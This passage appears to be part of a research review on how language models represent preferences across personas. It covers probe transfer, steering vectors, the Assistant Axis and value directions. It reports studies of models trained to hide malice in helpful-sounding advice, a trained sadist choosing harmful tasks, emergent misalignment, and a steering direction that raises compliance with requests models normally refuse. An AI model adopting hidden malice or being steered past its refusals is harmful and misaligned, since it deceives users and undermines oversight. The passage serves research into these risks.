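- an evil character named Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty

They measured the utilities of these six personas and the Assistant again on all 6,000 tasks. Most pairs had weak positive correlations, and the full range ran from −0.27 for the slacker and the evil persona to +0.51 for the mathematician and the strategist. Only the evil persona's utilities correlated negatively with the Assistant's.

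### Probes transferred between personas

Gilg and colleagues trained one probe per persona and applied each to the activations recorded under the other six, for 42 combinations. Their baseline was the correlation between the two personas' utilities, which is roughly how well a probe would be expected to do if it had learned only its own persona's preferences.

The transferred probe beat the baseline in all 42 combinations. The average across them was about 0.44 at every layer tested from 25 to 53. The most striking case is still the evil persona, whose utilities the Assistant's probe predicts at +0.24 even though those utilities correlate negatively with the Assistant's.

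These correlations are well above zero but much lower than a probe achieves on the persona it was trained on. The Assistant's probe accounts for about 75 per cent of the variance in the Assistant's own utilities. A correlation of 0.44 corresponds to 19 per cent of the variance, and the evil persona's 0.24 to 6 per cent.

Transfer was also lopsided. The contrarian's probe predicted other personas best and its own persona worst, while the slacker's did the reverse. The slacker's preferences are probably easy to predict because they depend mostly on how much work a task takes, which matters little to the other personas. Swapping the training and test personas changed the correlation by a median of 0.19, and by 0.45 for the evil persona and the mathematician.

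The cosine similarity between the probes' weights averaged 0.09 and never exceeded 0.31. Gilg and colleagues argue that the probes could still rely on the same features, and the earlier example of two probes with a cosine of 0 but correlated readouts supports their argument.

#### What the transferred probe predicts

The most informative analysis is of the errors. For the 30 combinations without the Assistant, Gilg and colleagues compared a transferred probe's predictions with three sets of utilities.

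| Utilities compared with the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Persona the probe was trained on | 0.67 |
| Persona whose activations it was reading | 0.43 |
| Assistant | 0.38 |

The predictions resemble the old persona's tastes more than the new one's. To see how the two combine, let r_T be the correlation with the training persona, r_E the correlation with the new persona, and ρ the correlation between the two personas' own utilities. The correlation with the training persona that remains after controlling for the new one is

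(r_T − ρ·r_E) / √[(1 − r_E²)(1 − ρ²)]

Gilg and colleagues found 0.67 for this quantity, and the averages in the table give the same value if ρ is about 0.2. With that ρ, the mixture of the two personas' utilities that best fits the predictions weights the old persona 0.61 and the new one 0.31. A transferred probe therefore mostly reflects the preferences it was trained on, but it also responds, less strongly, to the active persona.

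Gilg and colleagues also use the 0.67 to reject the simpler explanation that every probe detects some general quality that all the personas like. They argue that controlling for the new persona's utilities would remove such a quality and leave almost no correlation. This doesn't follow, because one persona's utilities are only a noisy measure of what all the personas share. With ρ at 0.2, a probe that detected only the shared quality would correlate at 0.45 with each persona's utilities, and the correlation would still be 0.41 after the control. The asymmetry in the table is a better argument against this explanation, because a probe for a shared quality would match the old and new personas equally well on average.

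They then tested whether every persona is the Assistant playing a role. If so, the probes' errors should lean towards the Assistant's preferences, even after accounting for the training persona and the new persona. The Assistant's influence ranked second, behind the mathematician's and level with Aura's and the strategist's, within the noise. Only the evil persona's influence was negative. So the probes show no special pull towards the Assistant.

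That is evidence against an underlying agent with the Assistant's preferences, but only a weak test of the single-agent view in general, because the agent's preferences could differ from the Assistant's. Several personas resembled the errors about equally well, as one would expect if those personas shared a small component, whatever its source.

With the number of tasks held at 2,000, training on four personas instead of one raised the correlation on a held-out persona from 0.49 to 0.71. This could mean that the personas share a preference direction, and that a probe trained on one persona mixes this direction with that persona's peculiarities, which average out over several. It could also simply be that a larger training set is more likely to include a persona that resembles the held-out one.

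### Steering under each persona

Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma under all six personas with the vector trained on the Assistant alone, again pushing one task up and the other down. On average, the chance of choosing the favoured task rose from about 5 to about 95 per cent, with an increase of between 81 and 96 percentage points for every persona. Pushing on only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect.

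The evil persona chose the harmless task when the researchers used the vector to push that task up. If the vector simply made the model follow its persona description more closely, steering would have favoured the harmful task whichever task the vector was applied to. Moving the description to an earlier message also made little difference.

In the earlier results, steering the Assistant toward one of two harmless tasks barely raised the chance that it chose that task, perhaps because harmless tasks already score near the top. Under the evil persona, which dislikes harmless tasks, the same steering raised the chance above 70 per cent, which supports that explanation.

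Steering is thus much more uniform across personas than prediction. The vector controls the evil persona's choices almost completely but predicts only 6 per cent of the variance in its utilities. One explanation is that steering acts on a late step that all personas share, something like "favour this option", while the information about which options a persona likes differs more between them. The vector could also make a task more prominent in the prompt, and Gilg and colleagues say they cannot exclude every explanation of this kind.

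In open-ended writing, the same vector's effects depended on the character. On questions about the model itself, positive steering raised the evil persona's evilness rating from 3.1 to 4.9 but left the Assistant's at 1.02, the bottom of the scale. The vector apparently strengthens whatever character is active. In the published example, the unsteered model declined to play the evil character, so some of the increase may come from the model being more willing to role-play.

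### Personas trained into the weights

All these characters came from a prompt. Characters trained into a model's weights are a better test of whether preferences share a direction, because the network itself has changed. The two experiments on such characters had different results.

Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied it to the activations of eleven publicly available versions that other researchers had trained to take on characters, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving ones. The probe's predictions correlated with each version's utilities more strongly than the original model's utilities did, although Gilg and colleagues picked the best of five layers for each version. The gain was largest for a version trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice.

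For Qwen-3.5-122B, the researchers trained their own sadist on 1,485 examples. It chose harmful tasks 78 per cent of the time and kept nearly all its ability in mathematics and general knowledge. Here the probe hardly transferred in either direction.

| Model and persona | Source of persona | Correlation of its utilities with the default's | Default model's probe on the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
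| Gemma-3-27B, evil | Prompt | −0.15 | +0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hidden malice | Training | −0.14 | +0.25 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B, sadist | Training | – | −0.10 |

In the reverse direction, the sadist's probe predicted the default model's utilities at +0.05. Each probe worked in its own context, scoring 0.94 for the default model and 0.71 for the sadist.

Gilg and colleagues call this a clear negative result, comparing it with the 0.4 to 0.7 typical of transfer between prompted personas. On Gemma, however, the standard was the correlation between the two personas' utilities, and using that standard here could change the conclusion. The sadist ranked harmful requests highest and mathematics lowest, roughly the opposite of the default model. If its utilities correlated at −0.5 with the default's, a probe that had learned only the default's preferences would score about −0.47, and −0.10 would be a sizeable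 shift towards the sadist's preferences. A correlation near zero can come from a probe that detects nothing or one that mixes two opposed sets of preferences in similar amounts.

The cause of the difference is also unclear. The Qwen experiment changed the model's size and architecture as well as the source of the persona, and the researchers gave the trained sadist a sadist prompt when they recorded its activations. Running the same prompted character on Qwen, or training the same sadist into Gemma, would separate these explanations.

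Gilg and colleagues have narrowed their claim in light of their results. In an abstract from May 2026, they called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the later version, which the results support better, they claim only that some preference information transfers between the prompted personas they tested. They also suggest that a smaller model may compress different personas' preferences into a common space, while a larger model keeps them separate.

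### Values with and without a prompt

A prompt might instruct a model to talk as if its values had changed without changing them much. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compares the two cases by finding two vectors for each of ten Schwartz values. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers repeated some on four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

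They started from 26,334 real user questions that touch on values. For a given value, the model answered each question once with no system prompt and once with a prompt telling it to prioritise that value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The difference in mean activations between the two groups gave an unprompted vector from the answers without a system prompt and a prompted vector from the answers with one.

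The two vectors for each value always had a positive cosine but were not identical. To find out what each contributes by itself, the researchers removed from each vector its component along the other, then steered with the two original and two reduced vectors. They measured the effect with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people with different values and asks respondents to rate how similar each person is to them on a 6-point scale. The vectors came from English text, but the questionnaire was in five languages. The table shows the average rise in the steered value's score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column is for free-form answers, which a language model scored from 0 to 10.

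| Vector | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean | Average | Free-form average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 1.86 | 1.37 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.29 | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 1.49 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.95 | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 1.28 | −0.58 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.31 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.89 | 1.96 | 1.62 | 0.52 |

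English vectors work in all five languages, so they don't depend on English words. Removing the overlap between the prompted and unprompted vectors leaves the prompted one with 73 per cent of its effect on the questionnaire and the unprompted one with 27 per cent. The researchers conclude that prompting adds something the unprompted vector lacks. But in free-form answers both vectors keep about half their effect, so what prompting adds seems to matter mainly for filling in questionnaires.

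The effects are also much smaller in free-form answers, where the prompted vector moves the score by 10 per cent of the scale's range, compared with 44 per cent on the questionnaire. The researchers chose the steering layer by its effect on the questionnaire, which probably inflates the questionnaire figure. A general tendency to answer "like me" could also raise the questionnaire score for any value. Their other main test avoids that problem by using dilemmas that set two values against each other, and both vectors steered those answers too.

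#### The shared part and the circle

For each value, the researchers also used singular value decomposition to split the plane containing the two vectors into a shared axis and a difference axis. If the unprompted vector is (3, 1) and the prompted vector is (3, −1), the shared axis is (1, 0) and the difference axis is (0, 1). The method returns a "shared" axis for any two vectors. If they are perpendicular, it is just the direction of the longer one. Finding the axis therefore doesn't show that the vectors have anything in common, so the axis has to be tested for useful properties.

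The ten shared axes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seem to partly reproduce Schwartz's circle, and two principal components together account for 72.5 per cent of the variance. The difference axes do not reproduce it. The researchers measured the fit by rotating and scaling the model's arrangement until it best matched the theoretical one. R² was about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four broad groups of values. This is a lenient test, because four points in a plane have only eight coordinates and the fitting uses up four of them. The match for all ten values is more convincing, because it was better than for random arrangements.

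They also looked at individual neurons, the units each layer uses to write to the residual stream. More neurons aligned with the shared axis than with either difference, and amplifying the shared-axis neurons often raised value scores more. However, only 5 to 9 per cent of the selected neurons had an identifiable value in their automated descriptions.

The unprompted vectors produced more varied wording than the prompted ones, which more often produced stock terms such as "success" for achievement. Probes trained to detect a value in the activations were about 95 per cent accurate by a standard measure, but steering with their weights raised the questionnaire scores only about two thirds as much as steering with differences in means.

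#### The part that all prompted values share

For each of the ten values, subtracting the unprompted vector from the prompted one gives a difference vector. The ten difference vectors have an average pairwise cosine of 0.48, and their mean direction accounts for 48 to 68 per cent of the variance among them. Prompting therefore shifts the vectors in a similar direction whatever the value.

The researchers interpret this as a general mechanism for following instructions. Steering along the mean difference made models better at obeying unrelated instructions, such as translating with a specified grammatical gender, but did little for tasks they apparently couldn't do anyway, such as strict formatting. It also made them more likely to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

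When a prompt tells a model to express a value, the answers that express it are also the ones that followed the prompt. Subtracting the activations for the other answers from the activations for these must therefore capture some instruction-following along with the value. Persona vectors made by prompting a model to show a trait probably have the same component. If researchers then estimate a preference factor from contexts with different prompts, the factor and the vector could match because both partly reflect how closely the model follows instructions.

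### Persona space and the Assistant Axis

Each persona so far has been a separate case, but Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that found the valence-assent axis, mapped 275 of them together in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play each character, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the activations over each role's answers to get one vector per role, or two if the model sometimes played the role only partially.

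The roles differ along few dimensions. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal components accounted for 70 per cent of the variance. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The researchers then placed the default assistant on these components. It lay near the professional extreme of the first and somewhere in the middle of the other leading ones.

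The Assistant Axis is the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean over the fully played roles. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to claim a human past or an invented name. Steering towards it reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a harmful character.

Some of this structure existed before the models were trained as assistants. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B read the instruct version's answers, its components were almost identical to the instruct version's. Steering two base models along the axis made them describe themselves more often as helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as having a religious purpose.

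This axis orders contexts, so it corresponds more naturally to a factor score than to a fitted utility. It could be compared with the principal components of Gilg and colleagues' sixteen personas, but the two teams used different generations of Gemma. A match would show that moving away from the assistant changes preferences consistently. It wouldn't show a core of preferences common to all the personas, because the axis only tracks which character is active.

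Results on the axis also suggest that "no persona" is not a fixed context. Lu and colleagues had three other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, even though nobody asked them to play a character. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variance in the change from the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. But messages in the same conversation tend to be alike, so the latest one also carries information about the earlier ones.

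Beckmann and Butlin found that the stored activations from a model's earlier answers also affect how it describes itself. In a conversation where Qwen 3 32B had come to claim consciousness, they shifted the activations for its earlier answers back towards the assistant persona, leaving the text unchanged. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the edit and a language model in all ten after it. They describe this result as preliminary, and it comes from a single conversation.

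Lu and colleagues tested whether the drift matters by preventing it. Whenever the projection onto the axis fell below a threshold τ, they raised it back to τ:

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h is the activation and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the projection is 3 and τ is 5, the minimum is −2, and the formula adds 2v. If the projection is already above 5, nothing changes. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, doing this at several layers cut harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They selected the settings using the same tests, so the trade-off may be a little worse on new ones.

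A utility fitted to choices made in short prompts may therefore describe a model's preferences only at the start of a conversation. Repeating the pairwise choices after 15 turns about grief or AI consciousness would test whether the model's preferences drift as its position on the axis changes.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a direction can stop tracking the property it is labelled with even when the model has not been assigned a persona. They studied factuality, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each answer filled in, and trained a classifier on the activations at the answer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their margin score is the classifier's score for the correct answer minus its score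 for the incorrect one, summed over the questions. It is positive if the direction still gives correct answers higher scores on average.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it two examples made the margin negative. This might only show that the direction represented the expected answer. The researchers therefore trained a new classifier on questions from both normal and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to find a direction that worked for both.

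That direction also reversed, but only for certain questions. They replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which a model talks about chakras and ends up declaring itself a god. The margin became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation but stayed positive for basic science questions. The model's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions.

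In a debate between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story on a similar theme had much less effect. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a role and that its representations adjust to fit. The direction's meaning may change with the context, or the direction may always represent something other than factuality, such as "what the current speaker would assert". The assistant normally asserts true things, so factuality and what the speaker would assert would look the same until the speaker changed. The second interpretation fits the details well, because a character who claims to be a god can still agree that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

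The same choice arises for the preference direction. If it always represented what the current character favours, it would be a stable feature of the network, but the preferences it represents could still reverse completely when the character changed.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction could have opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation, though not at every point they tried. Their experiments cover few conversations, and the correct answers to some of the questions about machine consciousness are open to dispute. But in Gilg and colleagues' experiments, the preference vector pushed choices the same way under all six personas. A researcher who has matched a direction to a factor in one context should therefore repeat the steering in others before assuming that even the sign of the effect will hold.

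### One agent, separate preferences or shared machinery

The single-agent view is intuitively appealing because every persona runs on the same weights. Prompted characters also fall back into the assistant's manner, as the evil persona did when it declined to play its part. But the evil persona's preferences run opposite to the Assistant's, and Gilg and colleagues found no special pull towards the Assistant in their probes. A weaker version of the view could still be true, in which the underlying agent has few strong preferences about tasks, or has preferences that task choices don't reveal. It is hard to say what experiment on task choices would refute that version.

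Three findings support the view that preferences are separate. Transfer to the trained sadist is near zero, cosines between probes are low, and transferred probes mostly predict the persona they came from. But this view cannot easily explain why all 42 transfers between prompted personas beat the baseline, or why one vector steers six characters with different tastes. It could still be right about larger models or about characters created by training.

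Shared machinery explains the most results, including the reversals in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that personas may share circuits because this lets a network of fixed size represent more, with only a few directions specifying which persona is active. If so, larger networks should share less because they have more room. The failures on Qwen-3.5-122B fit that prediction, as Gilg and colleagues note, but one large model with an unusual architecture can't establish a trend. Sharing in Gemma is also modest, because the persona a probe was trained on counts for about twice as much as the one it is reading.

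Beckmann and Butlin draw a distinction that could reconcile some of the conflicting results. They separate personas, which are stable profiles that a model tends to settle into, from roles, which are shallower performances on top of them. They cite work in which historical role-play left a model's representations of truth largely intact, while "emergent misalignment" changed them more deeply. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model malicious in general. On this account, a prompted villain may be the Assistant playing a part, which would explain why the Assistant's probe still works. The sadist trained into Qwen may be a different persona, which would explain why the probe fails there.

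The Llama results count against this explanation because the probe did transfer to a malicious character trained into the weights. But that model was much smaller and its training may have been lighter, so the comparison is imperfect. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that if language models have coherent preferences at all, these belong more plausibly to a persona than to the whole model. They rely partly on the reversal of Gemma's preference scores under the evil persona, which appeared in only one of the two models and at one position in the text.
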